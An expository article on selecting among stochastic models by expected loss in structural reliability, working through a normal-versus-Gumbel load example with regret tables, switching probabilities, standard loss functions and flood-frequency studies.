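# Choosing among stochastic models by expected loss

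## Why the same data can support several models

Choosing among stochastic models by expected loss is a method from statistics and structural reliability for deciding which probability distribution to use when several fit the available measurements. An engineer designing a bridge pier, a flood wall or an aircraft part has to describe uncertain loads and strengths. Distributions that fit the same few measurements about equally well can lead to quite different designs, and engineers usually respond by looking harder for the one the evidence supports best. In *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979) argued that physical and statistical evidence alone cannot determine which distribution to use, and that the engineer should treat the choice as a decision. In a decision, each outcome has a loss, a number for how bad it would be, and the engineer picks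 the act with the smallest average loss.

A stochastic model describes an uncertain quantity by a probability distribution or a random process. For example, the largest load that a structure will meet in its life could be modeled by a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) divides every model into a structure, here the bell shape, and parameters whose meaning depends on the structure, here the mean and standard deviation. He notes that statisticians routinely admit doubt about parameters but much less often about structure. In practice an engineer is unsure of both, but the effect of structure is easier to see alone, so we will assume that the mean and standard deviation are known and only the shape is uncertain.

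*Methods for model selection in applied science and engineering*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Field, defines a model use as the particular reason for having the model, such as design or the assessment of performance. A distribution can work well for predicting the load that a typical structure will meet but badly for setting the strength of the structure, though both are uses of a load model. Field's candidate models are those consistent with what is known, and there may be two or more because information is usually incomplete.

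### Two candidates for one load

Let the candidates for the largest load be the normal distribution above and a Gumbel distribution. Engineers often use the Gumbel for maxima, for instance the highest level of a river in each year, because the largest of many random values tends towards that shape under fairly broad conditions. It leans to the right and has a heavier upper tail than the normal, meaning that it gives more probability to very large values. Under it, the chance that the load stays below x is

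F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ is the location, the most probable value, and β is the scale, which governs the spread. A Gumbel distribution has mean μ + 0.5772β and standard deviation πβ/√6. A standard deviation of 20 therefore requires β = 20√6/π = 15.59, and a mean of 100 then requires μ = 100 − 0.5772 × 15.59 = 91.0. The two candidates now share their mean and standard deviation exactly, and differ only in shape.

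The load that the structure's lifetime maximum stays below with probability p is the solution of F(x) = p, which is x = μ − β ln(−ln p). For p = 0.99, this load is 91.0 + 15.59 × 4.600 = 162.7. Under the normal model, it is the mean plus 2.326 standard deviations, or 146.5.

| Chance that the largest load stays below the value shown | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| 90% | 125.6 | 126.1 |
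| 95% | 132.9 | 137.3 |
| 99% | 146.5 | 162.7 |
| 99.9% | 161.8 | 198.7 |

The normal and Gumbel models differ by at most a few units up to the 90% load, where the difference is half a unit. The gap grows to 16 units at 99% and 37 at 99.9%. The probability that the load exceeds a structure's capacity of 165.1 is 0.0006 under the normal model and 0.0086 under the Gumbel model, about fifteen times as high.

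A designer who wants a one-in-a-thousand chance of overload and assumes the load is normally distributed builds to a capacity of 161.8. If the load actually follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance of overload is about one in 94. A designer who assumes the Gumbel distribution builds to 198.7. If the load is actually normal, that is almost a quarter more capacity than needed, and the chance of overload is around four in ten million. The loss from each mistake requires a separate calculation.

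### What a measurement can tell

Measurements can in principle distinguish the two models. The likelihood of a model is the probability, or the probability density for a continuous quantity, that it gives to the observed data. For a recorded lifetime maximum of 120, the normal model gives a density of 0.0121 and the Gumbel 0.0085. The likelihood ratio is 1.4 in favour of the normal, which is weak evidence. A maximum of 140 would barely distinguish the models, with a ratio of 1.02. A maximum of 160 would favour the Gumbel by 3.4 to 1, but even if the Gumbel is true, the maximum exceeds 160 in only about one lifetime in 84.

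Likelihoods of independent observations multiply, so weak evidence accumulates. If the Gumbel is the true model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows on average by 0.09 per recorded maximum. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 then takes about 33 complete lifetimes of comparable structures, and more if the engineer must also estimate the mean and standard deviation from the same records. Each structure supplies only one lifetime maximum, which isn't known until the end of its life.

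Goodness of fit is a looser notion that describes how closely a model agrees with the data already in hand. It is commonly judged with a probability plot, whose axes are scaled so that data from a given distribution fall near a straight line. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, used such plots for sensors that stay fixed to an aircraft structure to detect cracks. For one type of sensor, they had thirteen crack lengths at which a sensor first raised an alarm, ranging from 4.35 to 6.50 mm. They plotted these lengths against four distributions, including the normal and the largest-extreme-value (Gumbel), and all four fit acceptably.

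### Short records and rare loads

Design depends on the far end of the distribution, where data are scarcest. According to *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (2026), seismic design commonly uses the 475-year level, which has about a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years if large events arrive independently at a steady rate. That is several times longer than seismometers have existed. The flood thresholds in *Hapi* (2026), a paper on river forecasting, come from a Gumbel distribution fitted to 44 annual maxima, from 1979 to 2022. The 100-year return period is 2.3 times as long as that record, a routine extrapolation in flood design, and the 500-year return period is 11 times as long.

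The quantity in the load example is what *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) calls a design-life level, a chosen quantile of the largest value over T years. Its method estimates the trend from the median of the maxima and reuses it for the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, shifting only the height of the curve, because the high quantiles in short records are too noisy to fit separately. The shape of the tail therefore depends largely on the middle of the data, where candidate models agree.

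Giovanis and Shields (2021), in *Imprecise Subset Simulation*, used artificial data to test how much data it takes to identify the right family of distributions. They drew samples of 25 to 1,000 values from a distribution they had chosen and computed the probability of each of seven families given the sample. For the yield stress of steel, which they had given a strongly skewed distribution, 100 values were enough to identify the family with 85% certainty. For the elastic modulus, which they had given a normal distribution with a spread under 8% of its mean, the family was still in doubt with more than 500 values, and they needed 1,000, because several families look nearly alike when the spread is that narrow. With small samples, the failure probabilities they calculated from the remaining candidates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

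Engineers seldom have 1,000 values. Zhang and Shields (2017), in *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities*, started from ten values of yield strength and kept seven families as candidates because ten values could not single one out. Draper points out that a fully general model for ten yes-or-no outcomes must give a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences. That leaves 1,023 free numbers to estimate from ten observations, and each further observation doubles the number of sequences. An analyst therefore has to exclude nearly every conceivable model in advance, for example by assuming that the outcomes are independent, so any list of two or seven candidates already rests on a good deal of judgement.

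The choice among the surviving candidates matters little when they lead to nearly the same design, as they sometimes do. Xia and colleagues had only ten specimens for another of their sensors, and six distributions put the crack length that the sensor would detect nine times in ten at between 2.3 and 2.6 mm. But people rate inspection methods by a more cautious figure, the 95% upper confidence bound on that length. The bound was 3.0 mm under the normal distribution and 4.5 mm under the Fréchet, which has a long upper tail. Both fitted acceptably, and the Fréchet fitted very well. Xia and colleagues advise that, unless the physics of the inspection favours one distribution, it is reasonable to choose the one with the largest bound. This is a sensible rule for aircraft, and it bases the choice on which error is worse because the fit could not settle it.

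In *Model Sensitivity in Stress-Strength Reliability Computations*, Neal, Matthews and Vangel (1991) of the US Army's materials laboratory calculated the chance that the stress on a part exceeds its strength. With normal distributions for both, they got about one failure per million. They then let one specimen in a hundred come from a distribution with the same mean and a wider spread. The predicted failures rose to 1,011 per million, although the new curves were almost indistinguishable from the old ones on a graph and the probabilities differed by less than 0.0005 in the extreme tails.

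They also checked whether a test of fit would detect such a difference. They took 100 values from a normal distribution and tested six candidates, the original normal and five slightly contaminated versions of it, and all six passed. The original normal received the lowest significance level, so a ranking by fit would have put the true model last. Predicted failures across the six ranged from under one to more than 4,200 per million. But at a modest reliability of 95%, contamination made no difference to the answer, so the problem is confined to designs that must almost never fail.

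An engineer could compare every measured strength with every measured stress without assuming the shape of a distribution, but Neal and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a reliability of one failure in a million this way would take about a million comparisons. A fitted distribution reaches such figures only by extrapolating. Neal and colleagues quote Alfred Freudenthal, an early theorist of structural safety, who held that extrapolation so far beyond observation can rest only on physical reasoning and that the resulting probabilities have no real significance as absolute numbers. He still accepted their use for comparing designs, but that defence is weaker if the ranking of designs also changes with the assumed tail.

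Codes of practice deal with this difficulty by convention. JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, asks engineers to calculate failure probabilities with standardized types of distribution, and to test any other type on a representative set of observations. A shared convention makes calculations by different engineers comparable, but it does not make the standard tail correct, and the Army results suggest that a test on 100 observations could do little to correct it.

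### The probabilities of the two candidates

Return to the load, and suppose that the measurements favour the normal over the Gumbel by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That is hardly more than a single recorded maximum of 120 would supply. To turn the ratio into probabilities the engineer needs a starting point, the prior probability of each model: the probability it had before the data, which may come from older measurements or from expert opinion. The posterior probability is the one it has afterwards. Zhang and Shields give the rule that connects them:

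posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other, averaged over each model's parameters. Here the parameters are fixed, so the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, 1.5. With equal priors, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 1.5, so the normal has probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and the Gumbel 0.4. An engineer who initially thought the Gumbel three times as probable, because the load is a maximum, would have prior odds of 1/3 and posterior odds of 1/2, and would still think the Gumbel twice as probable.

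With equal priors, the normal is the more probable model. Someone who selects models by probability would adopt it and estimate a 0.0006 chance that the load exceeds 165.1, yet there is a 40% probability that the true figure is 0.0086. The calculation so far doesn't depend on what the model is for, so the probabilities would be the same 0.6 and 0.4 for a footbridge, a dam or a table of average loads. Grigoriu and colleagues called the choice of distribution arbitrary in this situation, and they thought the problem was most severe where designers demand high reliability and have little information, as with the tails of loads.

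## The choice of a model stated as a decision

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 do not settle which model an engineer should use, because the engineer also needs to know what each possible mistake would cost. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, list four parts of a decision problem: the acts open to the decision maker, the unknown states of the world, a utility for every pair of an act and a state, and the probabilities of the states given the data. The decision maker takes the act with the highest expected utility. Loss is the negative of utility, so this is also the act with the lowest expected loss:

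expected loss of act a = Σ p(j) L(a, j), summed over the states j.

Here p(j) is the posterior probability of state j, and L(a, j) is the loss of act a if state j holds.

In the load example the states are the two models. Either the normal distribution describes the largest load or the Gumbel does, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that the engineer has to set the capacity of the structure, that each unit of capacity costs 1, and that an overload costs 10,000 in the same currency. The total bill is then c if the load stays below the capacity c, and c + 10,000 if it does not. The load remains random even for someone who knows the right model, so the loss of a capacity in state j is an average over the loads that model j allows:

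L(c, j) = c + 10,000 × (1 − F_j(c)),

where F_j(c) is the probability under model j that the load stays below c. This formula deals with the uncertainty about the load, and the weights p(j) deal with the uncertainty about the model.

### The best capacity under each model

An engineer certain of model j would choose the capacity c that minimizes L(c, j). Adding one small unit of capacity costs 1 and lowers the expected cost of overload by 10,000 times the probability density of the load at c. The loss is smallest where these two amounts are equal, which is where the density has fallen to 1/10,000.

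For the normal model, the density at c is φ(z)/20, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the number of standard deviations between c and the mean. Setting this equal to 1/10,000 gives φ(z) = 0.002 and z = 3.254, so the best capacity is 100 + 20 × 3.254 = 165.1. The density is also 1/10,000 at 34.9, but the cost has a local maximum there. For the Gumbel model, the same condition gives 191.8.

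The chance of overload at each model's best capacity is 0.0006 under the normal model and 0.0016 under the Gumbel. An engineer who is sure of the Gumbel builds a bigger structure and still accepts almost three times the risk. The Gumbel's heavy tail shrinks slowly, so more probability remains beyond the point where another unit of capacity is no longer worth its price.

### The loss of using one model when another is true

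The engineer is not certain of either model, and the capacity chosen under one may have to stand up to loads from the other. Let d_i be the best design for someone who believes model i. The loss of using model i when model j is true is the loss of that design in state j,

ℓ(i, j) = L(d_i, j),

and the expected loss of using model i is

Σ p(j) ℓ(i, j), summed over the models j.

The index i enters only through the design. Once the engineer has built the structure, the loads follow model j whatever the engineer believed.

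For example, the normal model leads to a capacity of 165.1. If the Gumbel model is true, the chance of overload at that capacity is 0.0086, which adds 86.0 to the structure's cost of 165.1, for a total of 251.1. The same calculation for the other three combinations fills the table.

| Model used | Capacity built | Cost if the normal is true | Cost if the Gumbel is true | Expected cost at 0.6 and 0.4 |
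|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 165.1 | 170.8 | 251.1 | 202.9 |
| Gumbel | 191.8 | 191.8 | 207.4 | 198.0 |

The expected cost of using the normal is 0.6 × 170.8 + 0.4 × 251.1 = 202.9. For the Gumbel it is 0.6 × 191.8 + 0.4 × 207.4 = 198.0. The Gumbel is therefore the better model to use, although the engineer still judges that the evidence favours the normal by 1.5 to 1. Using the Gumbel lowers the expected cost by 4.9 units, or about 2.4%.

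Averaging the losses over the models gives the same totals as averaging the models first and judging each design against the result. At a capacity of 165.1, for example, the average of the two models' overload probabilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.0038. Multiplying this by 10,000 and adding the capacity again gives 202.9. Vehtari and Ojanen note the same equivalence for a different loss, which grows as a model's predictions get further from those of the true model.

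### The probability at which the choice switches

How probable the Gumbel must be before it is worth using depends on the regret from choosing each model when the other is true. If the normal is true, using the Gumbel costs 191.8 when 170.8 was possible, a regret of 21.0, because the engineer spends 26.7 on extra capacity and saves only 5.7 in expected overload cost. If the Gumbel is true, using the normal gives a regret of 43.8, because the smaller structure saves 26.7 on capacity but adds a little over 70 in expected overload cost.

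Replacing losses with regrets cannot change which act is best. The regret in state j is the loss minus a number that depends only on j, so the expected loss of every act falls by the same amount. Vehtari and Ojanen note more generally that adding any function of the state alone to the loss leaves the best act unchanged.

Let q be the probability of the Gumbel. Using the normal has an expected regret of 43.8q, and using the Gumbel has one of 21.0(1 − q). The Gumbel is the better choice when

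21.0(1 − q) < 43.8q, that is, when q > 21.0/(21.0 + 43.8) = 0.32.

At q = 0.4 the expected regrets are 17.5 and 12.6, which differ by the same 4.9 as before.

The normal is worth using only if it is more than 43.8/21.0 = 2.08 times as probable as the Gumbel. With equal priors, the measurements must give a likelihood ratio above this value. Two recorded maxima of 120 give a combined ratio of 2.0, which is just short, and a third raises it to 2.8. If an engineer initially thinks the normal is three times as probable, the same measurements leave the Gumbel with a probability of 0.18, and the normal is the right model to use.

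Choosing by expected loss and choosing the more probable model give different answers only if the Gumbel's probability is between 0.32 and 0.5. In that range, choosing the more probable model increases the expected loss by up to 11.4 units, with the largest increase when the Gumbel's probability is just below 0.5.

If the two regrets were equal, the switching point would be one half. This happens under zero-one loss, which assigns the same loss to every wrong choice and none to the right one. Vehtari and Ojanen show that the expected utility of a model is then its posterior probability, so the best choice is the most probable model. They add that this choice ignores how the models predict. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) starts from a general utility u(M_i, γ), where M_i is the chosen model and γ is the unknown quantity that matters, and also obtains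 the most probable model as a special case. For the bridge pier or the flood wall, zero-one loss would mean that building too strong is as bad as building too weak.

### Choosing a model or choosing a design

So far the act has been the choice of a model, which then determines the design. The engineer could instead treat the capacity as the act and keep the two models only as states. The capacity then need not be 165.1 or 191.8. Each unit of capacity costs 1. At 165.1, one more unit would reduce the expected overload cost by 2.8, while at 191.8 the last unit reduced it by only 0.4, so the capacity with the lowest expected total cost lies between the two.

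Richard Smallwood, an engineer at Stanford, took this second view in *A Decision Analysis of Model Selection* (1968). He considered several forms of model for one process at the same time. Despite the title, he emphasized setting a vector of control variables, the quantities the decision maker can adjust, over selecting a model. Data matter in his framework because they change what the decision maker knows about the model's form and parameters. His example is a binary source, a process that produces a sequence in which each symbol takes one of two values.

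The engineers who brought decision theory to structural reliability, Grigoriu and colleagues, wrote instead of choosing the "optimal distribution", a probability law that a designer can then use. Field and Grigoriu (2007), in *Model Selection in Applied Science and Engineering*, generalized this to a method for selecting the best member of any class of candidate models. The best member depends on the available information, the class of candidates and the model's use, which enters through a utility function. In the load example, the information determines the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the class of candidates determines the rows of the table, and the use determines the costs in them.

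Field and Grigoriu contrast their method with maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the data most probable, and with the usual Bayesian methods. Those methods require data and don't account for how the model will be used, and Field and Grigoriu give examples in which they led to unsatisfactory models when data were limited. Expected loss can be calculated before any data are collected by using prior probabilities for the states, but the quality of the answer then depends on the quality of the prior.

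The candidate models may also be deterministic. An engineer can use a fixed design load as a model, although nobody believes that the load will take exactly that value. The fixed load can therefore be an act without being one of the states. The models that an engineer might use need not be the same as the models that might be true, and Vehtari and Ojanen treat the case in which they are the same as a special one.

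Field applied the method to the pressure load on a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, to the number of terms in a series approximation of a random process, and to the design of a network of sensors for tracking vehicles. Another Sandia report from 2005, *A decision-theoretic method for surrogate model selection*, applies it to surrogates, which are fast formulas used in place of a slow computer simulation. Engineers usually choose the surrogate that best fits the few simulation runs available, whatever its intended use. One of the report's two applications is estimating the minimum of a function. A surrogate can match the simulation closely over most of its range and still be wrong near the lowest point, the only region that matters for this estimate.

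Choosing a model is the same mathematical problem as choosing a design, except that the engineer may use only the designs d_1, d_2 and so on, one for each candidate model. The best model can therefore never have a lower expected loss than the best design. In the load example, restricting the choice to two capacities raises the lowest achievable expected loss, but the increase cannot be seen in the table.

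The restriction can still be worth accepting if using a model has its own cost. To account for this, Vehtari and Ojanen add to the utility a term that depends only on the model, such as one that favours models with fewer inputs. If using the Gumbel cost the engineer more than 4.9 units, perhaps for an extra study to satisfy a reviewer, the normal would become the better choice at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

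The wording also affects what counts as using a model. In the table, each model's design is the best one for somebody who believes that model. Vehtari and Ojanen call this the reference approach. They distinguish it from a projection approach, in which the engineer keeps only each model's form and chooses the parameters that work best under the overall beliefs. In the load example, an engineer who could widen the normal's standard deviation beyond 20 could arrive at any capacity above 165.1, including the cheapest one. The widened curve would describe ordinary loads less well but produce a better structure. If engineers may adjust parameters in this way, the choice between the normal and the Gumbel matters much less for this design, and the fitted standard deviation is no longer an estimate of the spread of the load.

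### Judging every act by the same states and probabilities

Each row of the table uses the same two columns and the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4, as the method requires. This requirement is easy to violate because it seems natural to use a model's own predictions to work out how well the model will do.

Suppose the engineer compares the expected cost of each model's design, calculated with that model's own probabilities. The normal model leads to a capacity of 165.1 and an expected cost of 170.8, while the Gumbel leads to a capacity of 191.8 and an expected cost of 207.4. The normal looks cheaper by 36.6 units. But this comparison ignores the models' posterior probabilities, so the engineer would pick the normal even if the Gumbel were 99% certain to be true. In that case the normal design's real expected cost would be 250.3, against 207.2 for the Gumbel design.

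Judged this way, a model looks good if it predicts few overloads, whether or not the prediction is credible. Consider a third candidate, a uniform distribution with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20, which spreads the load evenly between 65.4 and 134.6. The best capacity under it is 134.6, with no overloads and an expected loss of 134.6, far less than for either rival. The same design has an expected loss of 551 under the normal and 725 under the Gumbel. The uniform wins the comparison because it gives zero probability to the loads that cause the damage.

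Multiplying each model's own cost by its probability does not help either, because the product is low partly when the probability is low. A model with a probability of 0.01 would look best of all. The products are 102.5 for the normal and about 83 for the Gumbel, so this method favours the same model as the full calculation, but for a bad reason. The correct sum for each row has a term for every state, including those in which the model is wrong.

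Vehtari and Ojanen avoid the error by choosing each act under one distribution and evaluating it under another. For each model k, the engineer finds the act that would be best if that model were true, then evaluates all these acts under the one distribution that represents the engineer's actual beliefs. In the load example, that distribution is the 0.6 and 0.4 mixture of the normal and the Gumbel. *Better together?* (2017), a paper on statistical models built from linked parts, also takes the best act under each candidate and scores all of them under one distribution for the unknown states. In *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026), the acts are the candidates' predictions for new observations, and the common distribution is the process that generates the data. Nobody knows that process, so analysts often estimate the score by leaving out each observation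 in turn and predicting it from the rest.

Kamariotis and Chatzi (2023), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic model selection for monitored systems*, compared two models of a laboratory rig in which a small mass vibrates inside a heavy frame after a hammer blow. One model has a single mass and three uncertain parameters. The other includes the frame and has six. They defined the act as using one model or the other, and fitted both to the measured vibration of the small mass. Then they drew 1,000 sets of plausible parameter values for each model and used how closely the resulting curves matched the measurements as the utility. The average utility was 0.852 for the simpler model and 0.684 for the larger one, so they chose the simpler one, which also takes less computation.

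Each of these averages runs over the parameters of the model being assessed, so the two models share the measured record but not a set of states. The shared record prevents the worst form of the error, in which a model earns a good score just by predicting its own success. It is a weaker safeguard than a common probability distribution, because it is one past test that Kamariotis and Chatzi had already used to fit the models. *Choosing models*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, notes that some statisticians hold, with good reasons, that fitting models should be kept separate from assessing them.

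The two models also had different inputs. The one-mass model used the measured motion of the frame, which already contains the frame's own resonance, so its curve shows a resonance that the model cannot produce by itself. Kamariotis and Chatzi point this out and note that the choice reverses when the quantity of interest is the resonant frequencies of the whole rig, inferred from the small mass alone, because only the two-mass model can have two resonances. They argued for the reversal from the shape of the curves, without calculating utilities.

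A model's probability of failure can't be checked against a measured record, because nobody observes such a probability directly. Silionis and Anyfantis (2024), in *On decision-theoretic model assessment for structural deterioration monitoring*, had this problem with a steel specimen that they kept bent under load in salt water for about 20 hours while an electric current sped up its corrosion. Their candidate models ranged from a textbook beam formula, which assumes that the steel thins evenly, to detailed computer models of the corroded patch. Each gives its own probability that the stress exceeds the strength of the steel. Silionis and Anyfantis scored every candidate by how close its probability came to that of an "oracle", a computationally demanding model that uses a scan of the corroded surface made after the test.

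This gives all the candidates the same target, but it relies heavily on one model. The oracle is also simplified, since it divides the corroded patch into three zones of uniform thickness. An engineer choosing a model for a structure in service usually cannot scan the damage first. Silionis and Anyfantis therefore combine the score with a second one for agreement with the measurements, and let the analyst set the weights. An analyst who knows too little to build an oracle gives all the weight to agreement with the measurements, and the failure probability then no longer affects the choice.

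Their scoring formula also penalizes a candidate less for understating the danger than for overstating it by the same factor. It divides the difference between the logarithms of the two failure probabilities by the larger logarithm in absolute size, then subtracts the result from one. If the oracle gives one failure in 1,000, a candidate that gives one in 10,000 scores 0.75, and a candidate that gives one in 100 scores 0.67. In the load example, by contrast, building too weak caused more regret (43.8) than building too strong (21.0).

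## Where the loss comes from and how it changes the choice

In the load example, the price of 10,000 for an overload led to the choice of the Gumbel model, and that price could not have come from measuring the load. A loss depends on what the model is for, so it has to come from the people who will use the model or bear the consequences. Vehtari and Ojanen prefer a utility made for the application. They mention two from health research: quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of survival with quality of health, and one from a policy study that put a price on both data collection and accurate prediction of mortality. When nobody has worked out such costs, analysts use standard losses, each of which is based on its own assumption about which errors matter.

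In the table, y is what happens, and a is the act, which may be a predicted value or a capacity.

| Loss | Formula | Best act |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0 for picking the true model, 1 for any other | The most probable model |
| Squared error | (a − y)² | The mean |
| Unequal linear costs | k₁(a − y) if a is too high, k₂(y − a) if a is too low | The value that y stays below with probability k₂/(k₁ + k₂) |
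| Threshold cost | a + K if y exceeds a, otherwise a | The capacity at which the density has fallen to 1/K |
| Log score, as a loss | −log p(y), where p is the reported distribution | The distribution that the analyst believes |

### Zero-one loss

Under zero-one loss, only the states in which model i is wrong add to its expected loss, which is therefore

Σ p(j) ℓ(i, j) = the sum of p(j) over all j other than i = 1 − p(i).

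The last step holds because exactly one candidate is true, so the probabilities add up to one. The model with the largest p(i) has the smallest expected loss, which means that zero-one loss selects the most probable model. In the load example, the expected losses are 0.4 for the normal and 0.6 for the Gumbel. Setting the loss for a wrong pick to 500 instead of 1 multiplies all the expected losses by 500 and leaves their order unchanged.

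Zero-one loss suits problems where the aim is to identify the true candidate and every wrong answer does the same harm. For example, an inspector may have to decide which of three machines produced a faulty batch when only one can be stopped for repair. Zero-one loss works badly when some candidates nearly agree. Suppose the normal has a probability of 0.4 and two heavy-tailed distributions, almost identical over the range that matters, have 0.3 each. Zero-one loss selects the normal, although the probability of a heavy tail is 0.6. It treats picking one heavy-tailed distribution when the other is true as a complete mistake, even though that would hardly change the design.

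### Squared error

Squared error suits a user who needs a single predicted value and for whom errors in either direction are equally bad. The best prediction is the mean. If the user takes the prediction from model k while holding broader beliefs, Vehtari and Ojanen show that the expected loss is

variance of y + (mean of y − mean under model k)²,

where the variance and the first mean come from the broader beliefs. The variance is the same whichever model the user picks, so only the distance between the means can separate the candidates.

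The normal and the Gumbel tie if only the mean load matters, as it might for someone who owns a thousand similar structures and wants the average of their largest loads. Both models have a mean of 100, and so does any mixture of them. The expected loss is 400 for each, the square of the standard deviation, whatever the models' probabilities. The Gumbel's heavier tail does not affect this choice.

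When two candidates predict different values, squared error favours the more probable one, because the weighted average of the predictions lies closer to it. If the quantity of interest is the load that the structure stays below with 99% probability, the normal gives 146.5 and the Gumbel 162.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their average is 153.0, which is 6.5 from the normal's value and 9.7 from the Gumbel's.

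The rule can fail with three candidates. Suppose they predict 100, 130 and 140, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 121, so the model that predicts 130 is best because it is closest to the average, although the model that predicts 100 is more probable. *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, a paper on choosing which variables to include in a regression, also finds that with three models, the posterior probabilities alone give essentially no information about which is best. For normal linear models, it finds that the best predictor is often the "median probability model", which keeps each variable whose total probability, summed over the models that contain it, is at least one half.

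### Unequal costs and thresholds

Errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other. A power company that buys capacity in advance may lose k₁ on each unit it does not need and k₂ on each unit it lacks. Raising the capacity a by one small unit costs k₁ if demand is below a and saves k₂ if demand is above it. The expected cost and the expected saving are equal when the probability that demand is below a is k₂/(k₁ + k₂).

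If a shortage costs nine times as much as an excess, the company should buy enough capacity to meet demand with 90% probability. If its demand followed one of the two load models, that capacity would be 125.6 under the normal and 126.1 under the Gumbel, so the choice of model would hardly matter. If a shortage costs 99 times as much, the capacities are 146.5 and 162.7. Even then, the Gumbel is the better choice only if its probability is at least 0.45, so at 0.4 the company should use the normal.

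The load example has a threshold cost, meaning that an overload costs the same K whether the load exceeds the capacity by 1 unit or by 50. This is a fair description of a collapse, but it fits a flood wall less well, because water that barely tops the wall does less damage than water that stands two metres deep behind it. A slight overload costs little under a linear cost but the full K under a threshold cost, so a threshold cost gives the engineer more reason to worry about how often overloads occur.

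### The log score

When an analyst publishes a distribution without knowing who will use it, the usual loss is the negative of the log score, which also underlies AIC, a common criterion for comparing fitted models. Vehtari and Ojanen give two reasons to use the log score. It is proper, meaning that analysts expect the best score when they report what they believe, and local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability the distribution gave to what happened. They consider it a good choice when a distribution's asymmetry or tail thickness may matter.

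The log score still favours some uses over others. If the normal is true, its log score beats the Gumbel's by 0.187 per observation on average. If the Gumbel is true, it beats the normal by only 0.091. The Gumbel is therefore the better choice only when its probability exceeds 0.187/(0.187 + 0.091) = 0.67, about twice the switching point for the overload cost of 10,000. This threshold is high because low loads count heavily against the Gumbel, even though they are irrelevant to whether the structure fails. A load below 60 has a probability of 0.023 under the normal and 0.0007 under the Gumbel.

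### The same evidence with a cheaper overload

If the loss from an overload in the load example were 2,000 instead of 10,000, as it might be for a temporary platform, the best capacity under each model would be where the density falls to 1/2,000. For the normal model, this requires φ(z) = 0.01, so z = 2.715 and the capacity is 154.3. For the Gumbel model, the capacity is 166.6.

| Model used | Capacity built | Cost if the normal is true | Cost if the Gumbel is true | Expected cost at 0.6 and 0.4 |
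|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 154.3 | 160.9 | 188.5 | 172.0 |
| Gumbel | 166.6 | 167.4 | 182.2 | 173.4 |

The normal now has the lower expected cost, by 1.4 units, although the measurements, the candidates and their probabilities are unchanged. The regret is 6.5 from using the Gumbel when the normal is true, and 6.3 from the opposite mistake. The Gumbel is the better choice only if its probability is above 6.5/(6.5 + 6.3) = 0.51. Because the two regrets are nearly equal, choosing by expected cost is almost the same as choosing the more probable model.

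Repeating the calculation for other overload costs shows how the switching point moves.

| Cost of an overload | Capacity under the normal | Capacity under the Gumbel | Regret from the Gumbel if the normal is true | Regret from the normal if the Gumbel is true | Probability above which to use the Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148.9 | 155.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 154.3 | 166.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.51 |
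| 5,000 | 160.7 | 180.9 | 14.3 | 21.1 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 165.1 | 191.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 178.0 | 227.7 | 44.9 | 312.4 | 0.13 |

The regret from building too weak grows much faster than the regret from building too strong. If the Gumbel model has a probability of 0.4, the choice changes at an overload cost of about 5,200.

### Which information was worth having about floods

In the 1970s, flood engineers tested the value of knowing the loss. Slack, Wallis and Matalas (1975) ran Monte Carlo experiments in *On the value of information of flood frequency analysis*, and Houghton (1977) describes their method in *Birth of a Parent*. Slack and colleagues used random numbers to generate synthetic flood flows from several known distributions, called F-distributions, and then fitted assumed distributions, called G-distributions, to the samples. Because they knew the true distribution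 of every sample, they could compare each resulting design with the one based on that distribution.

The results were measured by the expected opportunity design loss, where opportunity loss is another name for regret. The loss has one weight for overdesign and another for underdesign, and it raises the design error to a power r, so it is proportional to the error when r = 1 and to the square of the error when r = 2.

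With no information about the distribution or the losses, assuming a normal distribution was generally better than assuming a Gumbel, lognormal or Weibull. Surprisingly, identifying the true distribution gave no improvement over using the normal. Fairly detailed knowledge of the ratio of overdesign to underdesign losses, together with limited knowledge of how skewed the floods were, reduced the expected loss considerably. The reduction described in the abstract came from having both, so the ratio alone may have been worth less.

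A likely explanation is that short records contain too little data to fit the more accurate distribution well. Fitting a skewed family requires estimating skewness, and Houghton describes such higher moments as often adding "more noise than signal". The distribution is also difficult to identify. Houghton applied a sensitive test for the lognormal to 188 American rivers with 50 years of records each. At the 5% level, the test rejected the lognormal for 14 rivers, when about nine rejections would be expected by chance.

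The normal distribution's advantage depended on the distributions that generated the synthetic floods. In *Quantile Estimation with More or Less Flood-Like Distributions*, Landwehr, Matalas and Wallis (1979) considered evidence that real floods have longer upper tails than the usual distributions allow. For the true distributions, they used six versions of the Wakeby, which has five parameters and can have a very long tail. They generated at least 20,000 records of 31 years from each version and fitted Wakeby, lognormal and Gumbel distributions to them. The most skewed version had a true skewness of 4.14, but the average estimate from its records was 1.69, so a typical record would make such a river look less prone to extreme floods than it is.

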